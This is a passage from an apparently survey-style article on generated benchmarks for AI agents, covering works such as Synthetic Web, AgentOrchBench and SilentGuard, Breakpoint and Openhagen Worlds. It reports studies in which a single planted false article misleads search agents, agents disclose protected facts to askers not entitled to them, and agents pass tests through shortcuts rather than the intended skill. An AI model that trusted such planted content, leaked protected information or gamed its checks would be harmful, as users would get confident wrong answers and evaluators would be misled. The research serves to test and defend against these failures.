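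Suppose Charlie asks his assistant who first mentioned Alice's medical appointment, and when. The program can look up the earliest conversation about the appointment that included Charlie. An earlier conversation between Alice and Bob doesn't count, because Charlie's assistant could not have heard it.

The answers to the ordinary factual questions come from a language model rather than the log, so this part of the ground truth is correct only if the model answered correctly.

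The log also shows which conversations contain the evidence for each question, so Zhang and Ma could measure how many errors came from retrieval. On questions that required reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 45.5% with the best memory system they tested and 70.0% when they gave it exactly the relevant conversations. Perfect retrieval would therefore have eliminated almost half of its errors.

In another set of questions, some askers weren't entitled to the answer. When the models had the relevant conversations, they disclosed the protected fact in 75–99% of these cases. With ordinary memory systems, they disclosed it in at most 19%. When they didn't disclose it, the reason was usually that they couldn't find it. With one exception, these systems also led to the right answer in at most 3% of cases where the asker was entitled to it.

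All these results come from one simulated world, so it is unclear how much they would change in another. The simulated messages were also about three times as long as real ones.

### Damaging code that works

A generator can start with something that already works instead of simulating a world. In *Breakpoint*, Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) damaged 30 popular open-source Python projects that had passed all their own tests. In some tasks, they had a program delete the contents of a function and told the agent which one. In others, they had a language model introduce a subtle error and told the agent only which tests were failing.

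The damage had to make at least five tests fail. To succeed, the agent had to make all the tests pass again, but it didn't have to restore the original function.

Because the generator has a record of the damaged function, Hariharan and colleagues could distinguish agents that failed to find the fault from those that found it but couldn't repair it. Finding the fault was a large part of the difficulty, since agents that identified at least one damaged function went on to solve the task in 59–92% of cases, depending on the model.

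When the location of the damage was secret, the checker also rejected any solution that left the damaged function unchanged, even if all the tests passed. This rule stops an agent from masking the symptoms with a change elsewhere in the code, but it could also reject a legitimate repair.

With this method, researchers can produce hard tasks without waiting for somebody to report a hard bug. In a set of 930 tasks, leading models of early 2025 solved up to 55% of the easier ones, but none of those in which the program had damaged four related functions at once.

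### Choosing the actions before writing the request

Authors of customer-service tasks normally write the customer's request and then work out which tools the agent must use. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, reversed this order to get a wider variety of tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. The program samples sequences of tools, such as looking up a reservation, searching for flights and changing the booking. It chooses each tool on the basis of the previous two, favouring combinations that a language model has judged plausible. It learns to avoid others, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it.
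2. It sorts 2,000 sequences into groups of similar ones and takes a representative from each group, which prevents near-duplicates.
3. A language model invents a customer who needs these actions, and creates the necessary database records. Running the tool calls on the database produces the correct end state.
4. Another model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vague or adding a flight on the right route that has no free seats.

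The first step matters because random sequences rarely make sense. Only 6.7% of uniformly sampled sequences were plausible, compared with 86.7% of those from the trained program.

Even a plausible sequence may lead to a request that leaves out something the agent needs to know. A test agent therefore tries each task with hints. The hints are the correct tool calls in scrambled order, with some details missing. If the test agent fails, the program generates the task again.

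Keren and colleagues evaluated this test on tau2-bench tasks whose defects were already known. It accepted none of the eight defective airline tasks and, judging from the reported results, about two of the nine defective retail tasks. They conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, but this depends partly on what share of the tasks are defective to begin with. Most of the retail tasks were sound, so most of those that passed would have been sound even with a weaker test. The test also shows only that an agent can reach the recorded end state, and a different end state might satisfy the customer equally well.

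The researchers manually examined the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and concluded that all were valid, which is some further evidence that the tasks are fair. They generated 278 tasks for $725, or about $2.60 each. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 72–94% of the original tasks, depending on the type of company and the simulated customer, but on only 34–61% of the new ones.

### One false article in a generated internet

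Generators can also plant a falsehood while leaving everything else unchanged. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four small imitation internets with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. GPT-5 invented the topics, organizations and events, recorded the facts, and wrote articles in the styles of news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. The researchers made 43% of the sites unreliable.

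They then wrote questions with answers taken from the recorded facts. To make sure agents had to search, they discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without tools in at least two of four attempts. This left 587 questions.

The agent could open articles and run searches, which returned ten results at a time. It could use these tools for up to 100 rounds, and its prompt advised it to be sceptical and compare sources. In the standard condition, it received ordinary search results. In the adversarial condition, a false article that contradicted the correct answer appeared at the top of its first search results, but all the accurate articles were still available.

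One question is about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million per violation. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that no other article mentions, and attributes the lower figure to an early draft of the law.

Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, compared the responses with the recorded answers.

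| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 gave almost three-quarters fewer correct answers when the false article was present. The two smallest models were almost always wrong anyway, so their results cannot show whether the article affected them.

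The agents searched only slightly more when they encountered the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it. In a typical failure on the question about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. The models' stated confidence remained high while their accuracy fell sharply, so a user would have received a precise answer with sources and little indication that anything was wrong.

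People who used the same search tools on a sample of 50 questions were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. The comparison slightly favours the people, because they apparently answered each question both with and without the article and may have remembered some answers.

Only one search result differed between the conditions, which is strong evidence that the false article caused the drop. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too heavily on the top result, but they did not test the same article further down the list, where a persuasive false article might do as much damage. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

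This kind of generator is also harder to reproduce than the invoice program. The researchers fixed the seeds, but that does not guarantee that GPT-5 will write the same article twice. Anyone repeating the experiment exactly would need the stored articles. Shah and Ozgur have not released the full collection, because others could adapt the method to mass-produce misinformation.

### Tools that report success and return the wrong number

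The agents in the Synthetic Web could have discovered the falsehood by comparing articles, but in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) planted faults that leave no trace in what the agent reads. Their benchmark, AgentOrchBench, uses a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. In each of its 36 main tasks, the agent must find how many records meet two or three conditions, such as being a tumour sample and having passed quality control. A program computes the correct answer directly from the records, while the agent has to query the catalogue through an API (an interface for other software) that returns only a count.

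The researchers then introduced faults that made the catalogue miscount. The faults included dropping the last condition, treating "and" as "or", capping the count at five, and adding one to the count. Every response still had status code 200, which means success, and repeating the query gave the same wrong number.

Without a fault, seven open models gave the right count in 84.9% of runs. With a fault, they gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, the right count in 16.4% and no count in 9.6%. Many of these right counts probably came from runs with one of the six faults, in which the catalogue ignored the word "not". That fault changes the result only if the agent's query contains a negation.

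An agent could have detected most of these faults with a few extra queries, because the counts must satisfy a simple equation. If *N* is the number of records that meet a condition, then

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

Suppose there are 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. The counts of passed and failed samples should add up to the total, as 90 + 30 = 120 does. If the catalogue does not apply the quality-control filter, it will return 120 for all three queries. The passed and failed counts then add up to 240 instead of 120, which shows that something is wrong even though no single response looks suspicious.

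Dip and colleagues had the harness run this check automatically and compared different ways of using the result.

| What the harness does when a count fails the check | Wrong answers with a fault | Right answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent, which may say that it cannot determine the count | 18.2% | 83.5% |
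| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did little to prevent wrong answers, although the agents noticed it. Their average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so a careful reader would have had some reason to doubt them. The agents still tended to give a number, perhaps because the task asked for one. Explicitly allowing them to give no count helped considerably on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

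SilentGuard, the researchers' own system, decides for the agent whether to accept a count. It repeats a failed check once, removes the count if the check fails again, and accepts only a verified count as the final answer. In runs with a fault, agents using SilentGuard gave the right count only 2.4% of the time. They gave no count 95.8% of the time, which made most failures visible instead of silent.

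Whether SilentGuard is worthwhile depends on how common faults are and how harmful a wrong answer is. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of the tasks had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

More capable models also failed. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 98.6% of runs without a fault, but gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with one. A warning reduced this rate to 11.3%. The same warning reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's rate only from 62.3% to 53.9%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. With SilentGuard, none of the three models had a rate above 1.4%. Company policy prevented the researchers from releasing the logs of these runs, so outsiders cannot examine why the models reacted differently.

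The check cannot detect every fault, and the researchers could measure what it missed only because they knew the true counts. They wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing SilentGuard, and tested the harness on 216 tasks without a model. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts. All of them satisfied the equation, so the researchers would have scored them as correct if the equation had been their only test. An alternative system that tried to repair failed counts released 102 wrong ones, and labelled 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

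Real services have similar faults. Dip and colleagues sent queries with plausible but incorrect filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one incorrect filter, reported success and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

The researchers also gave agents documentation for nine real APIs in which they had changed one filter name. The seven open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. Simply rejecting any filter name that the service didn't officially support lowered this to 21.0%, about the same as SilentGuard's 21.3%. Because the researchers introduced the mistakes themselves, these figures measure how agents deal with them but not how often agents would encounter them.

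### Loud and quiet faults

AgentOrchBench tests only faults that the tool conceals. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared concealed and announced faults on the same tasks to find out how much an error message helps. The 24 tasks come from an existing tool-use benchmark and involve simulated services such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. In each run with a fault, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally.

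Three of the faults were loud, meaning the tool returned an error message because it timed out, was unavailable, or rejected a parameter as though somebody had renamed it. In the quiet fault, the call succeeded, but the program altered the result before the agent saw it, for example by changing a number by 20–60% or removing an item from a list.

Six models completed 1,920 runs, some of them without faults. A language model that was not told whether a run had a fault then read what the agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of the 92 runs that both assessed.

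Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault, but in only 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference, because timeouts and altered results typically occurred at the same point in a run, and agents noticed 91.6% of the timeouts.

Even 58.8% probably overstates how often agents noticed the alteration, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded. If they would have reported problems at that rate without the alteration, they noticed about 44% of the altered results.

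Kraishan also tried telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result. They noticed 60.6% of quiet faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. More reasoning may not help either. In three pairs of related models, the reasoning versions noticed a smaller share of faults than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points overall, though three pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

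The altered results had almost no effect on the final state of the simulated services. In 60.4% of the runs, that state exactly matched the one from a fault-free run by the same model, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. A checker that compared only end states would therefore have found little wrong. But if an agent reads an altered account balance and repeats it to the user, the user gets a wrong answer even though the account itself is correct. Detecting that failure requires the generator to record the true balance and the checker to compare it with what the agent reported.

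## Testing the generator before testing the agent

A generator always has an answer on record, but the answer may be wrong, the agent may have no way to work it out, or the agent may reach it without the skill that the designer wants to test. A flaw in a hand-written task spoils one task, whereas a flaw in a generator can spoil every instance. In the invoice task, at least five things could go wrong:

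- The documents may not contain enough information, as with the cut-off invoice number.
- Several answers may be right, for example because the question doesn't say whether to include tax.
- The software around the task may have a bug, such as a search tool that never returns invoices from March.
- The agent may find the duplicates by a shortcut, such as picking the files with the latest creation dates.
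- The agent's developer may have trained it on thousands of folders from the same generator, so that it has learned how this program makes duplicates.

### Questions that no experiment can answer

A task is identifiable if the evidence that the agent can collect determines the answer. Some tasks fail this condition even with perfect measurements. For example, when a battery of voltage *V* charges an empty capacitor of capacitance *C* through a resistance *R*, the charge after time *t* is

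*q*(*t*) = *CV*(1 − e^(−*t*/*RC*)).

Doubling the voltage *V* and resistance *R* while halving the capacitance *C* changes neither *CV* nor *RC*, so the charge curve stays the same. An agent that can measure only the charge therefore cannot determine the three values separately. But the generator records all three, and its checker would fail the agent for not naming them.

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that looks for this problem. The program changes each unknown *θ*ⱼ slightly and records how much each predicted measurement *f*ᵢ changes, which gives a matrix of sensitivities, *S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ. If the rank of this matrix equals the number of unknowns, each unknown has a distinguishable effect. If the rank is lower, as in the capacitor example (three unknowns, rank two), the effects of some combination of changes cancel out, and the matrix shows which combination.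 The program then checks whether another experiment of the same kind would separate the unknowns. It considers only small changes around one set of values, so it can miss a second solution further away.

Few textbook systems have this problem. Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the program to 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations, and found 60 identifiable from the start. One needed an additional starting condition. No experiment that the rules allowed could identify the other, a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor.

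The problem also appears in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In two of its public worlds, the top grade for explanation depends on a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 models that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could identify the right explanation (p = 0.012). An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models could predict but not explain. That may be partly true, since more than half of the accurate models also failed in the answerable worlds, but the failures in the two faulty worlds are not evidence for it.

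Solving a generated task is another way to show that it is solvable. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates simulated systems on which an agent buys experiments and writes equations to describe the system. The agent is scored on how well its equations predict new experiments. Before accepting a system, the generator runs a procedure that is given the form of the equations, buys experiments at the same prices, and estimates only the coefficients. The agent's budget is 2.5 to 4 times the cost of the cheapest set of experiments that proved sufficient. When the procedure spends the whole budget, its equations must predict the hidden tests with an error of at most 8% of the system's variation, slightly stricter than the agent's pass mark of 10%.

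This procedure starts its estimates from the true coefficients, which agents don't have. When Ji and colleagues started from random coefficients and chose experiments at random, the correct equations passed on only 27 of 40 systems. Acceptance therefore shows that the budget is large enough, but an agent that finds the right form of the equations may still fail.

### More than one right answer

Agents in UNSATZ submitted 230 final programs that passed the hidden tests, and 224 of them contained different terms from the generator's program. Twenty-five had a different number of hidden variables. A checker that compared formulas would have failed 97% of these programs, although they predicted the system's behaviour well.

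Some of the 224 programs are probably not equivalent to the true ones, because a program passes with any error below 10%. In one simulated ecosystem, two populations each deplete a hidden resource. GPT 6 Astra submitted a program with an error of 9.1% that differed from the true one in which population depletes which resource. Like the drag equations in Chauhan's experiment, the program is good enough for forecasts but gets the mechanism wrong.

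### Bugs in environments written by language models

Designers increasingly have language models write the simulated shops, databases and tools that agents work with. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this produces faulty software. They had a model produce 50 sequences of changes to a simulated online shop that started with 51 tools. Each sequence first added a capability, then added shortcuts between existing data, and finally removed something. The model planned each change as an edit to a graph of the shop's data and tools, and a pipeline then turned the edit into code and tests.

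In 144 of the 150 new versions (96.0%), the researchers traced no test failures to real defects in the tools. The same was true of 13 of 15 versions (86.7%) in a smaller trial with an airline booking system.

Few of the failed tests revealed a broken tool. Of 810 failures in the shop, Li and colleagues attributed 292 (36%) to bugs in the tests themselves, 470 (58%) to rare cases with little practical effect, and 48 (6%) to real defects. The same paper also gives a second breakdown, with real defects at 10% of failures and test bugs at 51%. The two breakdowns are inconsistent, but in both, fewer than 1% of all tests revealed a broken tool.

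That percentage is a poor guide to how much damage a defect can do. In one version, the code used a date function without importing it, which broke 36 tests, apparently three-quarters of the 48. Any agent working in that version would probably have failed too, and a benchmark without such tests would have counted the failure as the agent's.

Li and colleagues removed defective versions before building the next ones, so that defects would not accumulate. If 4% of versions had acquired a defect at each of the three steps and passed it on, about 11.5% of the final versions would have had one. With the filter, 2 of the 50 final versions (4%) did. This is consistent with the filter preventing accumulation, although the researchers did not report an unfiltered run for comparison. The tests executed every changed line of code, but a line can run without doing the right thing, and the same pipeline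 produced both the code and the tests. The filter also missed rare cases, such as a tool that returned nothing where it should have returned a default value.

### A gate for every difficulty level

A task can be solvable and its software can work correctly, yet the task may still allow shortcuts. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) also tests for shortcuts, separately at each difficulty level. The suite has 27 families of generated tasks, from classic logic puzzles to simulated physics and chemistry, with 178 levels in total. In nearly all of them, the agent runs experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer.

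In the easiest level of one task family, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent has five tests, each of which can be run on any group of samples and is positive if the group includes the contaminated one. Since each test has two possible results, five tests can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 cases, so the agent has to halve the remaining samples every time. An agent that tested samples one by one and then guessed would succeed in only 6 of 32 cases, or 19%.

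Lorup builds every level in four stages:

1. The generator draws a hidden truth and writes the instructions. These include the complete scoring rule, with all tolerances and everything that ends the episode, so that an agent can't fail because of an unstated requirement.
2. A checker compares the agent's answer with the truth. Where an answer can take many forms, the checker compares behaviour. For example, it tests a proposed rule about triples of numbers on all 1,000 possible triples. A filter rejects instances that the allowed experiments cannot settle, the problem that Shetty and Braga-Neto documented.
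3. Scripted policies attempt 64 development instances, and the level must meet the limits in the table below.
4. Accepted levels form a ladder of increasing difficulty, and agents play new instances that Lorup keeps secret.

| Scripted policy | Required success rate | Out of 64 | What the requirement rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solver | At least 0.75 | 48 or more | Levels that are mostly unsolvable, or whose checker often rejects right answers |
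| Naive policy | At most 0.25 | 16 or fewer | Levels that an agent can often pass without deduction |
| Each shortcut policy | At most 0.35 | 22 or fewer | Levels on which one particular habit often passes for skill |

The reference solver gets only the information the agent gets. It tracks every hypothesis that fits the evidence, chooses the experiment that best divides them, and answers when one remains, so its success shows that the instructions and experiments contain enough information to find the answer. The naive policy is the strongest plausible method that involves no deduction, such as probing in a fixed order. Shortcut policies are narrower strategies, such as measuring only at the two safety limits. One of them submits the correct answer to a different instance, which would reveal whether the generator keeps producing the same answers.

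All 178 levels passed, usually by a wide margin. At every level, the reference solver succeeded on at least 78% of instances, the naive policy on at most 19%, and the strongest shortcut that counted towards the gate on at most 33%.

Because the solver may fail up to a quarter of the instances, an agent's score should be compared with the solver's on the same instances and not with 100%. A low score may reflect only a shortcut, even at 30%, because the limit allows a naive policy to pass 16 of the 64 instances, and a policy that passes exactly 16 could have a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 37%. When Lorup repeated the audit of 35 physics and chemistry levels on new instances, the naive policy passed 17 instances of one level, one more than the limit.

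### What the gate cannot rule out

The gate covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought to script, as Lorup acknowledges. For one scripted shortcut, Lorup also reports the success rate without applying the gate's 35% limit. The shortcut is in a family about controllers, where the agent has to tune two control loops, one inside the other. Tuning the outer loop as though the inner one were perfect succeeded on 44–72% of development instances of the longer tasks, because a fast inner loop often makes the assumption good enough.

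A level can also pass the gate without testing every skill it seems to need. Lorup ran all the allowed experiments in a fixed order and then applied the reference solver's analysis. This solved 98–100% of instances in a family about distinguishing chemical mechanisms, but only 2–28% in the family about number rules. An agent that succeeds in the first family has shown that it can analyse evidence, but not that it can choose experiments.

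The gate might also miss ambiguous instructions. If the person who set the CAD study's ambiguous bracket task had also written a reference solver, the solver would probably have used the depth the checker expected and passed. It would be a better test to have someone else write the solver from the instructions alone.

Finally, a shortcut that rarely works can still influence an agent in training. Lorup trained a small model on its own successful episodes, including some from a family about cause and effect, where some questions require the agent to intervene in a system and observe the result. Before training, the model skipped the intervention and estimated the answer from existing observations in 5 of 23 episodes. Afterwards it did so in 19 of 24, while its overall success in the family barely changed (11% before, 14% after). Such estimates are right only 7–16% of the time, far below the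 gate's limit, but the model's overall success rate was about as low. The generator logs every experiment, so a developer can keep successes that skipped the intervention out of the training data.

### A token limit that looked like difficulty

Even with a sound generator, scores can be misleading if the harness restricts the agent. Lorup first ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast model, at its default reasoning effort with a limit of 16,384 tokens per call. The model solved 32 of 84 of the harder instances. Lorup then ran the same instances at maximum effort with up to 393,216 tokens per call, and the model solved 57.

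| Type of task | Instances | Flash, default | Flash, maximum | GPT-6.1 Sol | Reference solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 42 | 19 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Three or five linked questions | 28 | 11 | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Eight or more linked questions | 14 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| All | 84 | 32 | 57 | 71 | 79 |

More than half of the original gap between Flash and the reference solver therefore came from the settings. Lorup changed the effort and the limit together, so their separate effects are unknown, but no call in the second run reached the new limit.

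There were already signs of a problem in the logs of a larger set of runs at the default settings. Episodes in which the final decision hit the token limit succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. But models also think for longer on harder instances, so the logs alone could not show whether the limit was causing failures. The effect was more obvious on the easier levels, where Flash solved only 58% of instances. There, 37% of its episodes ended without a valid action, almost always because the limit had cut off two turns in a row. Flash solved 93% of the rest.

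Lorup also replayed 40 failed Flash episodes from an earlier run and found no errors in the scoring or the simulators. These checks could not have revealed the token problem, because the tasks and the checker were working correctly. Lorup set the difficulty of these levels while looking at Flash's results, so the remaining gap between Flash and the reference solver is not a neutral measure of Flash.

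### Fresh seeds and contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if the agent's model has trained on its tasks or answers. Designers often present generated tasks as a solution, since a new seed makes memorized answers useless.

Practising on a generator still helps a model on tasks from a new seed, however. In a separate study, Lorup trained a model with nine billion parameters on simulated laboratory work. In each task, the model had to analyse an experiment, run a replication within a budget, and decide whether the original claim held up. After training on 384 generated tasks, its success rate on 30 tasks it had not seen before rose from 22% to 72%.

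Most of this gain did not carry over to other tasks, as it would have if the model had learned to evaluate experiments in general. On a different generated task, comparing two measurement methods, the model's success rate went from 14% to 13%. On a broader set of 632 laboratory problems, its score rose from 50.1% to 60.5%, but mainly because it finished more answers in the required format. On the problems it answered both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 64%.

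The training also changed the model's apparent rank. It beat Flash by 72% to 45% on the 30 new tasks, but Flash led by 84.9% to 60.5% on the broader set. Flash's much tighter token limits in the first comparison may explain part of the reversal. Lorup also trained the model only once. Even so, a buyer who relied only on the generated benchmark could easily have chosen the wrong model for general laboratory work.

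An evaluator can look for memorized instances by publishing some seeds and keeping others secret. If a later model scores 80% on the published instances and 50% on the secret ones, it has probably memorized some of the published answers. The evaluator would need about 170 instances in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 65% against 50%. Even a larger sample would not detect training on other instances from the same generator, because a model trained that way might score 80% on both groups.

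### Private keys, famous problems and held-out families

Designers have several partial defences against training on the test. In Openhagen Worlds, a secret key helps determine each test instance, so someone with the generator can produce unlimited practice tasks but not the test itself. UNSATZ similarly draws its systems from private seeds. Openhagen also runs a service that lets outside agents attempt the secret instances of the easier levels, revealing only what the agent sees and whether it succeeded. A user could still save the instances that an agent solved and train on them later.

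A new key also cannot produce new answers when the generator has few to choose from. Lorup compared 3,000 training answers with 64 development answers per level and found no repeats in 22 of the 27 families. Of the other five, four draw their answers from a fixed list, and one uses published models of biochemical reactions, with the same models recurring in training and testing.

A generator could produce a famous problem by chance, and a model might know the solution from a textbook. Lorup therefore excludes the puzzle of finding one false coin among twelve, along with textbook number rules and other standard examples. In twelve of UNSATZ's 20 domains, Ji and colleagues discard any system whose equations match one of 300 named laws, whatever its coefficients or variable names. Only about one in 20,000 candidates from two of the generators matched a named law. The rule would not exclude a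 system that differs from a named law by a single term.

Testing on held-out families is a more direct way to address practice on the generator. Lorup trained a small model on 23 families and tested it on the other four. On three of these, all experimental reasoning puzzles, its combined success rate rose from 8% to 17%, although it stayed at zero on one of the three. On the fourth, which involves faults in a network of pipes, it never rose above 1%. A gain on a new family is better evidence of a general skill than a gain on new seeds, but each of the three puzzle families has a close relative among the training families, so the model may not have had to generalize far. The test also depends on developers keeping the held-out families out of training. A company with access to all the generators could train on every family, and its model's score on secret instances would not reveal this.

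## Dimensions of capability and tiers of difficulty

Two agents that each solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks may fail for different reasons, which the score alone doesn't show. Designers therefore group tasks into dimensions by the capability they require and into tiers by difficulty. They can create a dimension by labelling finished tasks with the skills they seem to need, or by changing one generator setting while keeping everything else fixed. Only the second method shows what caused a drop in the score.

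### Labelling finished tasks

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,431 tasks, from settings such as shopping, banking and office work, by the capabilities they need. The ten capabilities include planning, tool use and data analysis. Most realistic tasks need several, so a task can have several labels, and its result counts towards the score for each one.

Counting each task toward every label it has can make a good skill look weak. Suppose 100 tasks are labeled only "tool use" and another 100 are labeled both "tool use" and "planning". An agent that uses tools well but cannot plan might solve 90 of the first hundred and none of the second. Its planning score would correctly be 0%, but its tool-use score would be 45%, compared with 90% on the tasks that don't require planning. A developer relying on these scores would work on both skills, even though the agent's main weakness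 is planning.

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, rate every task on every dimension. Their 149 tasks involve operating an Android phone, and each has a level from one to four for perception, understanding, decision, action and memory. These are the average success rates of nine agents:

| Dimension | Tasks at levels 1–2 | Tasks at levels 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 17.5% | 10.3% |
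| Understanding | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Decision | 18.0% | 13.5% |
| Action | 15.0% | 16.6% |
| Memory | 18.4% | 10.9% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that memory is the worst bottleneck, but the drop for memory (7.5 points) is only slightly larger than the drop for perception (7.2). The two are also hard to separate. In one of the paper's example memory tasks, the agent must let a timer run for about 20 seconds and then pause it. In an example perception task, it must pause a sound recording at 14 to 16 seconds. An agent that cannot follow a moving clock will fail both, and the failures will count against both memory and perception.

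The researchers also report that success falls at the higher levels in essentially all dimensions, which they take as evidence that the levels are sound. Success rises slightly in the action dimension, but the published percentages imply that only 15 tasks were at its higher levels, so the rise means little. One agent, UI-Venus-72B, solved three of the 15, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 48%.

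One way to test a capability label is to run an agent that cannot have the skill. Agentick, the suite of grid tasks, happens to allow this for memory, one of its six categories, because Berseth used harnesses that show the model only the current state of the grid. The best agent still scored 0.413 on memory, where 0 is random play and 1 is the reference solver, so an agent with no record of its earlier steps can earn a good part of the memory score. Berseth describes the categories as rough groupings, not a validated taxonomy.

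### Skills that always appear together

School tests mix skills too, and statisticians in education worked out decades ago under what conditions the results can separate them. They start from a table, the Q-matrix, that lists the skills each task requires. In DINA, a widely used model, a test taker who has all the skills a task requires passes with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip, and one who lacks any of them passes with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess.

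Here is what the model predicts for two skills, memory and ordering, if there are no slips or guesses:

| Skills the agent has | Task A needs memory | Task B needs ordering | Task C needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and ordering | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Memory only | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ordering only | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Neither | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If a benchmark contains only tasks like C, the last three agents get identical results. Adding tasks like A identifies the agent that has only memory, but the last two agents still fail everything. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2013) uses this case to show that any choice between those two agents reflects only what the analyst assumed beforehand. In a well-known set of results from a test on subtracting fractions, such assumptions often led the model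 to classify people who had answered every question wrong as having most of the skills.

Tasks like B solve the problem. In general, every skill needs at least one task that requires that skill and no other.

More testing does not make up for a missing kind of task. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* *of the DINA Model*, proved what the table must contain if the analyst also has to estimate the slip and guess rates from the same results:

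- Each skill has a task that requires nothing else.
- Each skill appears in at least three tasks.
- After setting aside one single-skill task per skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining tasks.

Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 people taking a test that broke the last rule. The test had one task for each of two skills and eight tasks that required both. Two sets of estimates fitted the results equally well. In the first set, people who lacked the relevant skill passed each single-skill task by guessing about 20% of the time. In the second set, they did so 32% of the time on one task and 5% on the other.

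AI researchers now use similar methods on finished benchmarks. *SkillEval* (2026) describes a system that extracts a list of skills from existing questions, builds the table, and trains a neural network to estimate how well each model has mastered each skill. The proofs above concern a simpler model than this network, but no method can determine from the results alone whether an AI model lacks memory or ordering if every question requires both.

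### Crossing the settings

With a generator, designers can produce the missing tasks. In a factorial design, they combine every value of one setting with every value of another. Suppose an agent has to process a folder of invoices using a list of approved suppliers. The list either stays visible or appears only once at the start, and the agent may process the invoices either in any order or only by date. An agent might have these success rates:

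| | Any order | By date |
|---|---|---|
| List stays visible | 96% | 90% |
| List appears once | 60% | 30% |

The 96% score shows that the agent can read invoices and submit an answer, so a lack of those skills does not explain the lower scores. Hiding the list lowers the score by 36 points on its own, and fixing the order lowers it by 6. If these effects added up, the score with both changes would be 54%, but it is 30%, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. Perhaps tracking dates makes the agent more likely to forget suppliers. A benchmark with only the 96% and 30% tasks would show the 66-point gap but not its cause.

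The number of combinations grows quickly. Five settings with two values each give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024, so researchers cross only the few settings they care most about. *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find the cause of a fault in a series of measurements, crosses two noise levels with two ways of submitting an answer. Each combination uses the same test samples, so an unlucky draw of hard samples cannot be mistaken for an effect of noise. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) lets researchers change the budget, tools or instructions separately, and it removes clues about the subject matter because models differ in their knowledge of a given field. The maze study also varied its settings, by adding and removing switches and gates.

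Researchers can also test different combinations of models across the parts of an architecture. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a system with three roles: filtering research ideas in earth observation, writing hypotheses and judging them. The experiment tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role, for a total of eight combinations. If each role had used only one model, high scores from a generous judge would have looked like the result of good hypothesis writing.

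*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tests three models in each of three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Across the nine combinations of two models and two harnesses, switching harness changed which model scored higher in six. The researchers chose models with similar scores and ran each model in each harness only twice, so chance probably contributed to some of the reversals. Still, a profile of strengths and weaknesses describes a model and its harness together.

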